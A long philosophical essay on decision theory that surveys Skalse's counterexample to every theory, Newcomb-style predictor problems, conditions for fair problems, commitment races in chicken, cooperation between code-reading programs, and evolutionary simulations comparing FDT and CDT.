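Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, shows how to design, for any decision theory, a two-box problem that defeats it. The method doesn't require provability logic.

In the problem for a given theory X, a chooser can take one of two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque. The organiser has left it empty if X permits taking it in this situation, and has put $2,000 in it otherwise. The chooser knows all this.

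Skalse assumes that X always permits at least one choice. (Some theories don't, such as Richard Jeffrey's ratificationism, which requires a choice to look best even once the agent has settled on it.) There are then three cases:

- X permits only the transparent box. The opaque box holds $2,000, so followers of X get $1,000 and anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000.
- X permits only the opaque box. It is empty, so followers of X get nothing and anyone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000.
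- X permits either box. The opaque box is empty, so anyone who always takes the transparent box gets $1,000, while a follower of X gets either $1,000 or nothing.

In each case, a theory that recommends the better box serves its followers better than X does.

Suppose an EDT agent faces the version built around EDT and knows that she follows EDT. She treats taking the opaque box as proof that EDT permits taking it, and therefore that the box is empty, so she takes the $1,000. FDT and UDT agents do the same in their own versions, because they imagine the contents of the box changing with their decision. Followers of other theories can work out what these agents will do and take the $2,000.

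A CDT agent facing the CDT version can't settle on an answer, because whatever probability she gives to the opaque box being full, she has to abandon it once she works out what CDT permits. If the probability is above 50%, CDT permits taking only the opaque box, so that box is empty. If it is below 50%, CDT permits taking only the transparent box, so the opaque box is full. At exactly 50%, CDT permits taking either box, so the opaque box is empty.

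### Randomising and patching

X could prescribe randomising. If its followers take the opaque box with probability p > 0, X permits taking that box, so the box is empty and they average $1,000 × (1 − p). That is less than the $1,000 they could have had for certain.

If p is one in a million, a follower of X gets only a tenth of a cent less than a follower of the best rival theory. But randomising gains her nothing, because she would have had the full $1,000 if she had always taken the transparent box. It narrows the gap only by ensuring that the opaque box is empty for everybody else. The gap between a theory and its best rival is therefore a poor measure of how well the theory serves its own followers.

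If X permits either box, a follower who happens to take the transparent one does as well as anybody. Skalse replies that her success is due to her own choice, since X would also have allowed her to take the opaque box and leave with nothing. (In Skalse's text, the lucky follower finds $2,000 in the opaque box, but this is impossible in the set-up, where that box is empty whenever X permits taking it.) Someone could refine X by adding a clause that tells its followers which box to take, but the organiser can then build a new problem around the refined theory. If a theory's advice depends on the agent's prior, he can build the problem around both the theory and the prior.

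### Versions with a predictor

The idea is older than Skalse's paper. *Problematic Problems for TDT*, which drnickbone posted on LessWrong in 2012, uses it against timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT. Box A always holds $1,000. Before the chooser enters the room, Omega simulates a TDT agent facing this same problem, then puts $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent takes only box B, and nothing if it takes both.

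A TDT agent reasons as in Newcomb's problem, takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A CDT or EDT agent can work out that the simulated agent took one box, so she takes both and gets $1,001,000. If Omega raises the amount in box A to nearly $1,000,000, the CDT and EDT agents each get almost twice as much as the TDT agent.

Randomising doesn't remove the TDT agent's disadvantage in a second problem from the post. Omega presents ten boxes, simulates a TDT agent many times, and puts $1,000,000 in the box that the agent is least likely to take. If several boxes tie, Omega uses the one with the lowest number. A TDT agent does best by choosing each box with equal probability, which gives her a 10% chance of the money. Any other agent can work this out and take box 1, which is certain to contain the money. With a thousand boxes, the TDT agent's chance falls to 0.1%, so the loss from being the simulated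 type can be far larger than in Skalse's problem.

Commenters on the post looked for ways to avoid the problem. Suppose Alice and Bob run TDT programs that are identical except for a comment containing the owner's name. If Omega reveals that it simulated Alice's program, Bob can see that he isn't the simulated agent, so he takes both boxes. But one commenter pointed out that agents who treat such small differences as making their decisions independent may stop cooperating with each other in a prisoner's dilemma, and that Omega can always simulate Bob's program instead, in which case Bob loses.

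In another forum version, the predictor is openly prejudiced against the supposedly best decision-maker. It offers a choice between $1 and a second prize, whose size depends on a simulated test of the agent's rationality. The second prize is $2 if the agent behaves in the test as the supposedly best decision-maker would, and $100 otherwise. That decision-maker therefore leaves with $2 and some other agent leaves with $100, even though the predictor never looks at any agent's source code.

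This version is weaker than Skalse's because the money depends on how the agent behaves in a separate test. An agent may earn the $100 by choosing badly in that test, and she would lose out if she faced it for real. Skalse's problem involves no other test, and it needs no predictor because the organiser only has to work out what X permits, which must be possible if anyone is to follow X.

### What the argument proves

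For every decision theory X, there is a problem in which some rival scores higher than X. So no theory scores highest on every problem in a class that includes such a problem for each theory.

It doesn't follow that every two theories each beat the other somewhere. Consider a class that contains only the versions built around EDT and FDT. Assume that everyone can work out what the two theories permit, and that FDT agents see no link between their own procedure and EDT's advice. The scores are:

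| | Version built around EDT | Version built around FDT |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| FDT | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| CDT | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Always take the visible money | $1,000 | $1,000 |

EDT and FDT each win once, but both weakly dominate the rule of always taking the visible money. CDT is the top theory, and it stays on top unless we add the version of the problem built around it.

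It also does not follow that some theories are undominated. Suppose we compare theories on the class of problems where agents who behave alike get the same expected payoff, whatever theory they hold and whatever they would do in other problems. Let X+ be a theory that agrees with X everywhere except in X's own version of Skalse's problem, where it recommends the better box. X+ scores higher than X in that problem, unless X's followers happen to take the better box anyway, and the same as X in every other problem in the class. So X+ weakly dominates X. Another theory, X++, weakly dominates X+ in the same way, and so on without end.

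If we add mind readers who pay people for following X, X+ does worse than X in those cases and no longer dominates it. Even without them, X+ improves on X in only one contrived situation, so a follower of X who never expects to face that situation has little reason to switch. Being weakly dominated is a minor objection to a theory when the dominating theory differs from it only by a patch like this.

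### Conditions for a fair problem

Advocates of X can say that Skalse's problem is unfair and shouldn't count, but they then need a principle that excludes it. The principle should presumably also exclude Greene's example of a demon who kills followers of CDT, but most advocates of X will want it to allow Newcomb's problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate unfairness with "alphabetical decision theory", whose followers pick whichever act comes first in the alphabet. The rule usually works badly, but its followers do well if a predictor rewards them and punishes everyone else. Causalists sometimes say that Newcomb's problem favours one-boxers in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree because they think it is unfair to reward people directly for their decision procedure, but fair to reward them based on a prediction of what they will do. It is much harder to argue that someone has no say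 in what she does than that she has no say in which procedure she runs.

Under their informal definition, a problem is fair if its payoffs depend only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand. This excludes the demon and the prejudiced predictor's separate test. In *Fair problem class*, Yudkowsky (2017) allows payoffs to depend on an agent's choices and policies but not directly on her algorithm. For example, it is fair to offer $10 to anyone who picks X over Y, but unfair to offer it to anyone who picks X because it comes earlier in the alphabet.

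Greene imposes a similar condition, theory-extensionality, which requires that the conditions for reward or punishment make no essential reference to the theory the agent employs. He compares his demon to a trial in which somebody poisons every patient who receives a flu treatment. The patients on the placebo do better, but we learn nothing about the treatment from that. Newcomb's problem satisfies his condition because the predictor rewards a predicted choice of one box, whatever theory leads to it.

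Problems can also be sorted by which facts about the agent's behaviour may affect her payoff. In the narrowest class, only the acts she has actually performed may affect it. A wider class also allows her payoff to depend on what she will choose in a decision she faces during the problem, so others may respond to a prediction before she acts. Newcomb's problem belongs to this class. The widest class, which suits updateless theories, allows her payoff to depend on her whole policy.

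These conditions have to apply to the way a problem produces its payoffs, not just to the payoffs people have received so far. Suppose a vaccine makes people with one gene ill for a month and everyone else ill for a day, and only people with the gene have ever taken it. Everyone who took the vaccine got the same result, but that result still depended on their genes.

Most of these conditions let Skalse's problem through:

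| What may affect the payoff | Skalse's problem | Newcomb's problem | Demon who kills followers of CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only acts the agent has performed | Fair | Unfair | Unfair |
| Only her actual or predicted behaviour in the problem (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Fair | Fair | Unfair |
| Only her policy | Fair | Fair | Unfair |
| Anything except the theory she employs (Greene) | Fair | Fair | Unfair |

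Skalse's problem passes even the strictest of these tests. The organiser can fill the boxes without knowing who will choose or what theory she holds, and two people who take the same box get the same amount. The set-up mentions a specific theory, not whichever theory the chooser holds. The problem is also winnable, since anyone can take the better box.

CDT's followers do worse than followers of some other theory even in the narrowest class, where nobody responds to predictions of the agent, because the version built around CDT belongs to that class. A causalist might have expected CDT to do as well as any theory there.

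Yudkowsky and Soares note this difficulty in a footnote, where they imagine someone who has a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses this game, while Carl the causalist and Eve the evidentialist might win. Yudkowsky and Soares find this intuitively unfair to Fiona and suggest comparing her score with Carl's in a game where he has to act differently from a copy of himself. But they don't know how to find the matching game in general, or whether one always exists.

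It is easy to find a matching game for Skalse's problem. In it, a perfect predictor examines each chooser and leaves the opaque box empty if there is any chance that she will take it. Anyone who takes the opaque box gets nothing, so the best possible result is the $1,000 from always taking the transparent box. EDT, FDT and UDT agents all get that $1,000.

A contributor to the forum discussion *is agent simulates predictor a fair problem* proposes a stricter condition, under which the reward may depend only on your choice or on predictions of your choice. Newcomb's problem meets this condition because the predictor examines whoever is choosing. Skalse's problem doesn't, because the contents of the box depend on X's advice even when the chooser doesn't follow X.

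The stricter condition, however, would exclude most games between different people. If your opponent follows X, your payoff depends on what X recommends to him as well as on your own choice. A rule against naming theories would be too easy to evade, because the organiser could describe X as a computer program or do the opposite of what Fiona does.

Treating two theories equally doesn't solve the problem either. In a variant that a commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* took from a follow-up post, Omega tosses a fair coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent or a TDT agent, whichever agent is playing, and fills box B if the simulated agent takes one box. The TDT agent takes one box and averages $500,000, while the CDT agent takes both and averages $501,000.

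The TDT agent couldn't catch up by copying her. If both types took both boxes, each would get only $1,000. Another commenter concluded that the CDT agent is still making a mistake. Whatever the other type does, a type averages $499,000 more by taking one box than by taking both. The CDT agent ends up with more because she benefits from the TDT agent's choice to take one box without giving up the extra $1,000 herself. The commenter who passed on the variant thought that "fair" was therefore the wrong word, and that such problems differ from others because the best result available to one agent may be worse than the best result available to another.

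### When two agents face the same problem

In Newcomb's problem, causalists can say that one-boxers get richer only because they find more money in the boxes. Skalse points out that this reply isn't available here, because the opaque box has the same contents for every chooser. One could also object that the comparison is unfair because followers of X and of a rival theory Y have different evidence, and so face different problems. If someone knows that she follows X, her taking the opaque box would mean that X permits this choice and that the box is empty, whereas a follower of Y can take the same box without learning anything about X.

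To assess this reply, Skalse distinguishes three senses in which two agents might face the same problem:

- Their situations are physically equivalent if they have the same possible states and acts, the acts have the same consequences, and the outcomes have the same utilities.
- They are experientially equivalent if the agents make the same observations before choosing.
- They are epistemically equivalent if the agents assign the same probability to every proposition when they choose.

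Usually, agents in physically equivalent situations make the same observations and so have the same beliefs. In Skalse's problem, followers of X and Y are in physically equivalent situations and make the same observations, but they have different beliefs. If a fair comparison requires the agents to have the same beliefs, the argument against X fails.

A commenter on drnickbone's post made much the same reply, arguing that any agent who doesn't follow TDT knows she isn't the agent in Omega's simulation. The TDT agent lacks this information because of the theory she holds, not because of anything she decides.

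But requiring the same beliefs also rules out some comparisons in Newcomb's problem, and Weatherson raised a similar objection to Ahmed's defence of evidentialists. An evidentialist and a causalist who know their own theories will expect different amounts in the opaque box, so they can be compared only if they can't predict their own choices. Anyone who excuses X in this way therefore has to give up a standard argument for one-boxing, at least when the agents know themselves well.

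Schwarz's and Ahmed's criteria for comparing one-boxers with two-boxers also give opposite verdicts here. Everything outside the agents' control is the same in Skalse's problem, so it meets Schwarz's criterion, and a causalist who adopts that criterion has to count the version built around CDT as a genuine loss. An evidentialist can excuse her loss in the version built around EDT if the information Ahmed holds fixed includes what each agent can infer from knowing her own theory, but she then has to give up the same comparisons in Newcomb's problem.

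Skalse also considers the reply that X is right to recommend the transparent box, even though Y's followers get more. X's followers get $1,000 if it recommends the transparent box, and would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one.

But Y's followers seem right to take the opaque one. If both groups are right and face the same problem, then what is rational depends on which theory one already holds. Skalse finds it unclear how to spell out such a view and suspects that it amounts to saying that the agents face different problems. That seems only partly correct to me, because one can also say that the agents face the same problem but differ in what they can bring about.

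 That difference also explains why Skalse's result is compatible with the proof that a best theory exists.

### Why a best policy can still exist

M is the theory that one should adopt a policy with the highest expected utility under the prior. It is top over problems in which an agent's expected payoff depends only on her own policy. Skalse's method produces a problem that defeats M, as it does for any other theory, so that problem must have some feature that excludes it from this class.

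The opaque box's contents depend on what M permits, so for a follower of M they depend on her own policy. If her policy is to take the opaque box, it is empty, so that policy is worth $0 to her. Taking the transparent box is worth $1,000, so she does that instead. For everyone else, what M permits is fixed. The opaque box holds $2,000 whatever they do, so they take it. Each agent picks the best policy available to her, but the same policy has different values for different agents. The proof compares agents only when each policy has the same value for all of them.

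Suppose we give each policy a single value by treating the contents of the opaque box as fixed for everyone. Taking the opaque box is then worth either $0 or $2,000. If it is worth $0 and M's followers know this, M permits only the transparent box, so the opaque box holds $2,000. If it is worth $2,000 and they know this, M permits only the opaque box, so it is empty. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so M's followers can't know the value of every policy in this problem, although the proof assumes they do.

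Modal UDT is vulnerable in much the same way once its axiom is chosen. An organiser can design a problem, work out what the agent does in it, and reserve the best outcome for agents who do something else. A stronger axiom would solve that problem, but the organiser could then design another around the agent that uses it.

Greene suspects, but has not proved, that no theory is best across all suitable problems. Skalse's problem seems to meet his conditions for a suitable problem, read literally, and if it does, it proves his claim. If he tightened those conditions to exclude payoffs that depend on any theory's advice, he would need a different example.

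Greene doesn't think this would undermine his approach. No act is best in every situation, and he sees no reason to expect more of theories. On his view, the rational act in a given problem is the one recommended by a theory that does best in that problem.

This principle leads to a contradiction if we treat it as a theory and build Skalse's problem around it. If it permits taking the opaque box, the box is empty, so the most successful theories recommend the transparent box and the principle doesn't permit taking the opaque one. If it doesn't permit taking the opaque box, the box is full, so the most successful theories recommend it and the principle permits taking it. Greene could answer that he offers a standard for judging choices, not a procedure for making them. But an agent who asked what the standard required of her in this problem would still get no consistent answer.

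## When other agents respond to the theory you use

Skalse's organiser defeats a theory by designing a problem around it. In games between agents, a theory can do badly even if nobody designed the game to defeat it, because its followers' payoffs depend on what the other players choose, and those players may choose differently once they know whom they face. The proof that a best theory exists assumes that no other agent adapts to the way an agent chooses, so it doesn't cover these games.

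### Three opponents in the prisoner's dilemma

Two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. They get 7 each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. Whatever the other player does, defecting raises a player's own payoff by 3 and lowers the other's by 6.

Suppose a player knows whether her opponent is an exact copy of her, someone who always defects or someone who always cooperates. Her score is then:

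| | Exact copy | Always defects | Always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| EDT, FDT and UDT | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| Cooperate with everyone | 7 | 1 | 7 |

The copy reasons exactly as she does, but in another room, so neither choice affects the other. A CDT agent takes the copy's choice as given and defects to gain 3. The copy does the same, so both get 4. An EDT agent cooperates because her cooperating is conclusive evidence that the copy cooperates too. FDT and UDT agents cooperate because they see themselves as choosing for both players. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use to introduce FDT, each player gets $999,000 more when both cooperate than when both defect.

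The other two opponents' choices are independent of hers, so an agent following any of the four theories defects against them. EDT, FDT and UDT therefore weakly dominate CDT over these three pairings. A causalist may object that only the CDT agent has to play against a defecting copy.

The copy doesn't have to be exact. If the opponent matches the player's choice with probability q, whether the player cooperates or defects, cooperating has an expected payoff of 7q + (1 − q) and defecting has an expected payoff of 4q + 10(1 − q). Cooperating is better when q is above 75%.

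CDT agents can also do better than FDT agents. Suppose FDT and CDT agents play each other at random and can't tell which kind of opponent they have. Let f be the share of FDT agents. An FDT agent knows that the others like her will decide as she does, so cooperating is worth 7f + (1 − f) = 1 + 6f and defecting is worth 4. She cooperates if more than half the population follows FDT. A CDT agent defects, and when the FDT agents cooperate he gets 10f + 4(1 − f) = 4 + 6f, which is 3 more than they get. If 80% of the population follows FDT, FDT agents average 5.8 and CDT agents 8.8. The FDT agents still have no reason to switch as a group, because everyone would then get 4.

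### A driver who never swerves

In the game of chicken, Alice and Bob drive straight at each other, and each can swerve or drive on. If both swerve, they get 6 each. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 10. If neither does, they crash and get −50 each.

Now suppose Alice knows that Bob never swerves. She gets 2 if she swerves and −50 if she doesn't, so she swerves if she follows CDT or EDT. She also swerves under FDT, provided Bob would go straight whatever she decided. Bob gets 10, which is 8 more than Alice, even though she responded as well as possible to an accurate prediction and he may not have reasoned at all.

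Suppose some drivers never swerve and the rest always do. The stubborn drivers do better on average only if they make up less than 1/14 of the population, or about 7%. If their share is s, they average 10(1 − s) − 50s = 10 − 60s, and the others average 6(1 − s) + 2s = 6 − 4s.

If Bob can choose what kind of driver to be, Alice's willingness to swerve gives him a reason to become stubborn. Alice has the same reason if Bob is willing to swerve, so each wants to commit first. The first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do it before noticing that the other has, they crash. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this as a danger for agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how they came to have their options.

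UDT seems to avoid this problem, because an updateless agent can refuse to reward a commitment even after somebody has made it. Suppose Bob predicts Alice's policy and commits to driving on if he expects her to swerve, and that with probability r he would drive on whatever she did. Alice gets 2 if her policy is to swerve for a committed driver, and an average of 6(1 − r) − 50r = 6 − 56r if her policy is to drive on. Driving on is therefore the better policy when r is below 1/14.

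She could also deter him without always risking a crash. If she drives on slightly more than one time in fifteen, a committed Bob averages less than the 6 he would get if both swerved. But against a driver who can't be deterred, her average falls from 2 to about −1.5.

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that such policies don't remove the race. Alice's calculation depends on her prior about Bob, and Bob may be an updateless agent with a prior of his own. If he is more than 14/15 sure that she will swerve for a committed driver, committing looks better to him than a guaranteed 6. If she is equally sure about him, they both commit and crash, even though each followed the policy with the highest expected utility by their own prior.

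They might have avoided the crash by finding out more about each other first, but Soto points out that an agent who bases her action on what she learns about her opponent also gives him a way to influence it. He can do so even if she never sees his move, because she may work out what he will do by thinking hard about his incentives. She may therefore want to commit before she has thought much at all. She also can't avoid the problem by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use, because that decision would depend on what she had learned.

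In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because she can learn anything and still respond as her earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that her earlier self still had to decide which acts should depend on which information. Agents with different priors will decide this differently, and he saw no general reason to expect their policies to be compatible. He granted that agents may discover that most kinds of reflection are safe, which would make the races less of a problem.

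Yudkowsky's reply shows why information needn't hurt a single agent with a good prior. But it doesn't settle which of two agents should give way when each hopes to make the other do so. UDT can recommend driving on or swerving, depending on the prior, so whether UDT agents do well at chicken depends on both players' priors.

Commitments can also help the players. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, notes that credible commitments could lock in incompatible demands, but could also let each party promise to cooperate only if the other has made the same promise. Computer programs that can read each other's code can make such promises.

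### Programs that read each other's code

In an open-source game, each player submits a program that reads the opponent's program and then chooses an act. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs such that no player could do better by changing only her own. In the prisoner's dilemma, two programs that always defect form a program equilibrium. So do two copies of CliqueBot, a program that cooperates only with programs identical to itself. A player who replaced her CliqueBot with a program that always defects would get 4 instead of 7, because the other CliqueBot would defect too.

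CliqueBot's cooperation is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy's code is enough to end it.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study a more flexible program called FairBot. It searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if there is one, and otherwise defects. As long as everything Peano arithmetic proves is true, no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

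Vladimir Slepnev showed that two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though each needs a proof that the other will cooperate and it seems just as consistent for both to defect. His proof uses Löb's theorem, by which Peano arithmetic proves S if it proves "if S is provable, then S is true".

Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If S is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate and S is true. Peano arithmetic proves this implication from the code of the two programs. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves S, and both searches succeed. The argument works even if the two programs are in different languages. It assumes an unlimited search, but the 2016 paper proves a version of Löb's theorem for programs that look only for proofs up to a certain length.

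FairBot also cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, so it gets 7 when it could have got 10 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. This second proof uses an extra axiom, that Peano arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot exploits unconditional cooperators but still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself. It weakly dominates FairBot when the possible opponents are unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors, FairBots and PrudentBots.

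Adding one more opponent can change this. Suppose it cooperates only with programs it can prove would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. FairBot would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, so the new opponent cooperates with it and FairBot gets 7, while PrudentBot would defect and so gets only 4. Barasz and colleagues study a class of programs that choose by what they can prove about their opponents' behaviour. They note that, for any two programs in this class that don't always act alike against the others, some program in the class cooperates with the first and defects against the second, and another does the opposite.

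No program does best against every opponent. For any program X, let Y be a program that cooperates with every program except X. Against Y, X gets at most 4 and every other program gets at least 7.

Y responds to X's code rather than its actions, so an advocate of X can call the game unfair. But programs can also fail to cooperate when nobody is trying to punish them. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of FairBot variants whose cooperation takes stronger and stronger axioms to prove. Any program in their class that defects against an unconditional defector will fail to reach mutual cooperation with every variant past some point in the series. They suggest that PrudentBot may still be good enough against the programs it is likely to meet, but they don't know how to make that idea precise.

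How kind a program sounds is also a poor guide to how it will behave. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) compares DUPOC, which defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, with CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Both search only for proofs up to a certain length. If that limit is high enough, two DUPOCs cooperate, as two FairBots do, but two CUPODs defect, because Löb's theorem implies that each will find a proof that the other will defect.

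The 2022 paper conjectured that when DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, but it did not prove this. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proved it for a specific proof system. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns DUPOC into CUPOD and every proof into another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must choose opposite acts. DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it must be the one that defects. With the payoffs above, DUPOC gets 10 and CUPOD gets 1.

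### Theories in an evolving population

If a theory's score depends on its opponents, one way to compare theories is to let the population of opponents evolve and see which theory spreads. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) does this with three games. The simulations compare FDT with CDT and some simpler rules, but exclude EDT because Topper considers it too flawed and unpopular.

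Topper's prisoner's dilemma has the payoffs given earlier. A population of 10,000 starts with equal numbers of CDT agents, FDT agents and unconditional cooperators. Before each game, each player receives a signal of the other's type, which is right 90% of the time. After 100 rounds of random pairings, the program copies 1% of the agents and removes 1%, with high scorers more likely to be copied and low scorers more likely to be removed. It also gives 0.1% of the population a new type at random before the next generation begins.

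FDT agents cooperate if the signal indicates that their opponent follows FDT, and defect otherwise. In the first generation, they average 6.8, against 6.1 for CDT agents and 3.1 for cooperators. FDT comes to dominate the population, including in six runs with random payoffs and in one that starts with a large majority of CDT agents. But with that starting majority, FDT spreads only if there is mutation. Without mutation, CDT agents continue to outnumber FDT agents by about nine to one.

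The result also depends on how accurate the signal is. If it is right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents never cooperate and do no better than CDT agents. At about 65%, FDT agents eventually take over.

This is good evidence that agents who can recognise their own kind benefit from cooperating with them, but weaker evidence for FDT in particular. A simple program that followed the same rule without any theory behind it would spread just as well. EDT agents who recognised each other would presumably cooperate too, since each would treat her own choice as evidence about the other's.

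The theory that spreads is also not always the best one for everyone to hold. Even when all of Topper's agents follow FDT, they defect whenever the signal is wrong, so they average 6.7. A population of unconditional cooperators would average 7, but a defector who joined it would get 10 every time.

For the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, Topper uses 3,000 agents, a predictor that is 99% accurate, and boxes worth $10,000 and $1,000. The expected payoff is $9,910 for FDT agents and $1,100 for CDT agents. FDT spreads so quickly that the population looks the same after 200 generations whether or not everyone starts with CDT. When Topper picks the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy at random, FDT quickly takes over in three of six runs. This is unsurprising, because taking one box pays more on average only if the predictor is accurate enough for the sums at stake.

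Topper hoped to settle the dispute over this problem empirically instead of by philosophical argument. But the simulation runs every agent through the whole problem, including the prediction, so it scores them ex ante. If each round started with an agent looking at two full boxes, CDT would spread instead.

In the last game, everyone guesses a number from 0 to 100 and tries to come as close as possible to two-thirds of the average guess. The population starts with equal numbers of FDT agents, CDT agents and agents who guess at random. In the first round, the CDT agents guess 23.68 and the FDT agents guess 21.05, which is two-thirds of the average. The population eventually settles at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT.

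This result depends on Topper's assumption that CDT agents ignore each other when they estimate the average because they treat their own guesses as independent of other CDT agents' guesses. But a CDT agent can predict what people like her will guess without thinking that she controls it. If the CDT agents did this correctly, they and the FDT agents would all guess 20 in the first round and be right. Topper acknowledges that the CDT agents' reasoning in this game is rather shallow.

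Topper chose all three games, and FDT is not known to do worse in any of them. CDT would do better in a simulation of the game in which Alice consults FDT before deciding how much to give Fred. If a population played several games, which theory did best would depend on how often each game came up and how much was at stake.

Later evolutionary studies have compared other ways of reasoning, and they don't identify a single best one either. *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (2025) reports a stable mixture in which 60% of players reason one step ahead with an optimistic bias and 40% maximise their payoffs without reasoning about others. In one of the games in *Coordinating cooperation in stag-hunt game* (2025), expected-utility maximisers can't invade a population that cooperates by following a simpler procedure.

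The closest successor to Topper's prisoner's dilemma is a simulation by Duclaux and colleagues in which eight programs compete instead of decision theories. Each program can read its opponent's code, and programs that score above the average become more common. Both players get 2 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but every population they sampled ended up cooperating fully. When they gave the programs less information about each other, cooperation generally fell, much as it did when Topper weakened the signal.

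DUPOC survived alone in some of these populations. In most, it coexisted with unconditional cooperators and a program called TitForTatBot, and all three scored 2. No program in the set can do better against a population of DUPOCs than DUPOC itself does. But DUPOC isn't the best choice against every opponent. It gets 2 from an unconditional cooperator, while a defector gets 3. It gets 0 from OBot, which cooperates only with the unconditional cooperator among the programs in the set.

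## Whether there is a neutral measure of success

Simulations of evolving populations rank theories by their followers' average payoff, which requires deciding whose payoffs to average and what to hold fixed when comparing them. Caspar Oesterheld argues that decision theorists have no agreed way of doing this, even for a single problem. He suspects that finding a metric is "decision theory-complete", a joking reference to computer science, where a solution to a complete problem could be used to solve every other problem in its class. He means that settling on a metric would be about as hard as settling on a decision theory, and that anyone who had one could easily work out the other.

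### A score for every theory

This section compares three ways of scoring a choice. The evidential score is the average payoff of people who make that choice after seeing the same things. The causal score is the choice's payoff when everything outside the agent's control stays fixed. The policy score is the average payoff people would get if they were all given that way of choosing before the problem began. The table shows how much better or worse one option does than the other. It uses the payoffs given earlier and assumes that predictors stay accurate whatever policy people have.

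| | Evidential score | Causal score | Policy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem: one box instead of two | +$799,000 | −$1,000 | +$799,000 |
| Smoking lesion: smoking instead of abstaining | −$199,000 | +$1,000 | +$1,000 |
| Transparent boxes, both full: one box instead of two | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$979,010 |

A textbook EDT agent makes the better choice in every row when judged by the evidential score. The same is true of a CDT agent judged by the causal score, and of FDT and UDT agents judged by the policy score. Each agent makes the worse choice in at least one row when judged by any of the other scores.

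Schwarz finds the same difficulty in the claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals whenever the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour. If "depends" means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT, and evidentialists will say this is the right standard. Causalists will reply that Newcomb's problem doesn't qualify, because the payoff also depends on the opaque box's contents, which the agent can't control. Schwarz sees a reading on which FDT agents do better in the long run in many fair problems, though not all, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

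One defender of FDT answers Oesterheld that a problem's utilities already supply the measure, and that a real experiment using a problem called XOR Blackmail could show that EDT is wrong. A homeowner hears that her house may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect predictor, known to be honest, finds out whether it does. He writes to ask her for $1,000 only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has no termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't. An EDT agent who receives the letter pays, because paying proves that she has no termites.

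Suppose 500 houses have termites and 500 don't. If all the owners follow EDT, the 500 without termites receive the letter and pay, and the average loss across all 1,000 owners is $500,500. If all the owners follow FDT, the 500 with termites receive the letter and refuse, and the average loss is $500,000, which is $500 less.

But an evidentialist who had received the letter would average only over people who received one. Among them, the EDT agents lost $1,000 each and the FDT agents lost $1,000,000 each. Both sides would accept the data and still disagree about which average to use. The average over all the owners seems more sensible here because refusing to pay doesn't give anyone termites. But that is a causal reason, and an evidentialist hasn't agreed to judge by causes.

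### What "the most utility" has meant

Even the case for FDT relies on several measures. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill collects passages in which Yudkowsky and Soares compare theories by the utility they achieve. Depending on the passage, they seem to mean:

- what agents who follow the theory get over their lives;
- the average from facing one dilemma repeatedly;
- expected utility, without saying when they calculate it;
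- what a theory tends to achieve in practice;
- results in fair problems only;
- utility in possible worlds other than the one the agent is in.

A choice that does well on average can do badly in a particular case. In Bomb, an agent who takes Left does very well on average over many repetitions but burns to death in the case she is facing.

The lifetime measure is the most common, but MacAskill thinks it is relevant to a different question from the one CDT and EDT address. He distinguishes a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. In chess, checkmate is the standard for who has won, but a player does better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early, than by thinking only about checkmate. Philosophers offer CDT and EDT as standards for judging acts. If FDT is instead a procedure for doing well over a lifetime, the three aren't rivals. FDT wouldn't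 be the best procedure either, since no human brain could carry out its calculations all day, and MacAskill is glad that he doesn't use any of the three theories this way.

Demski replies that FDT's advocates can score the output of an agent's algorithm for a given input, rather than a whole procedure. It then doesn't matter whether the agent's brain could manage the calculations all day. He scores by the prior, which answers the charge of vagueness but doesn't show that a causalist should care about that score once she knows what is in the boxes.

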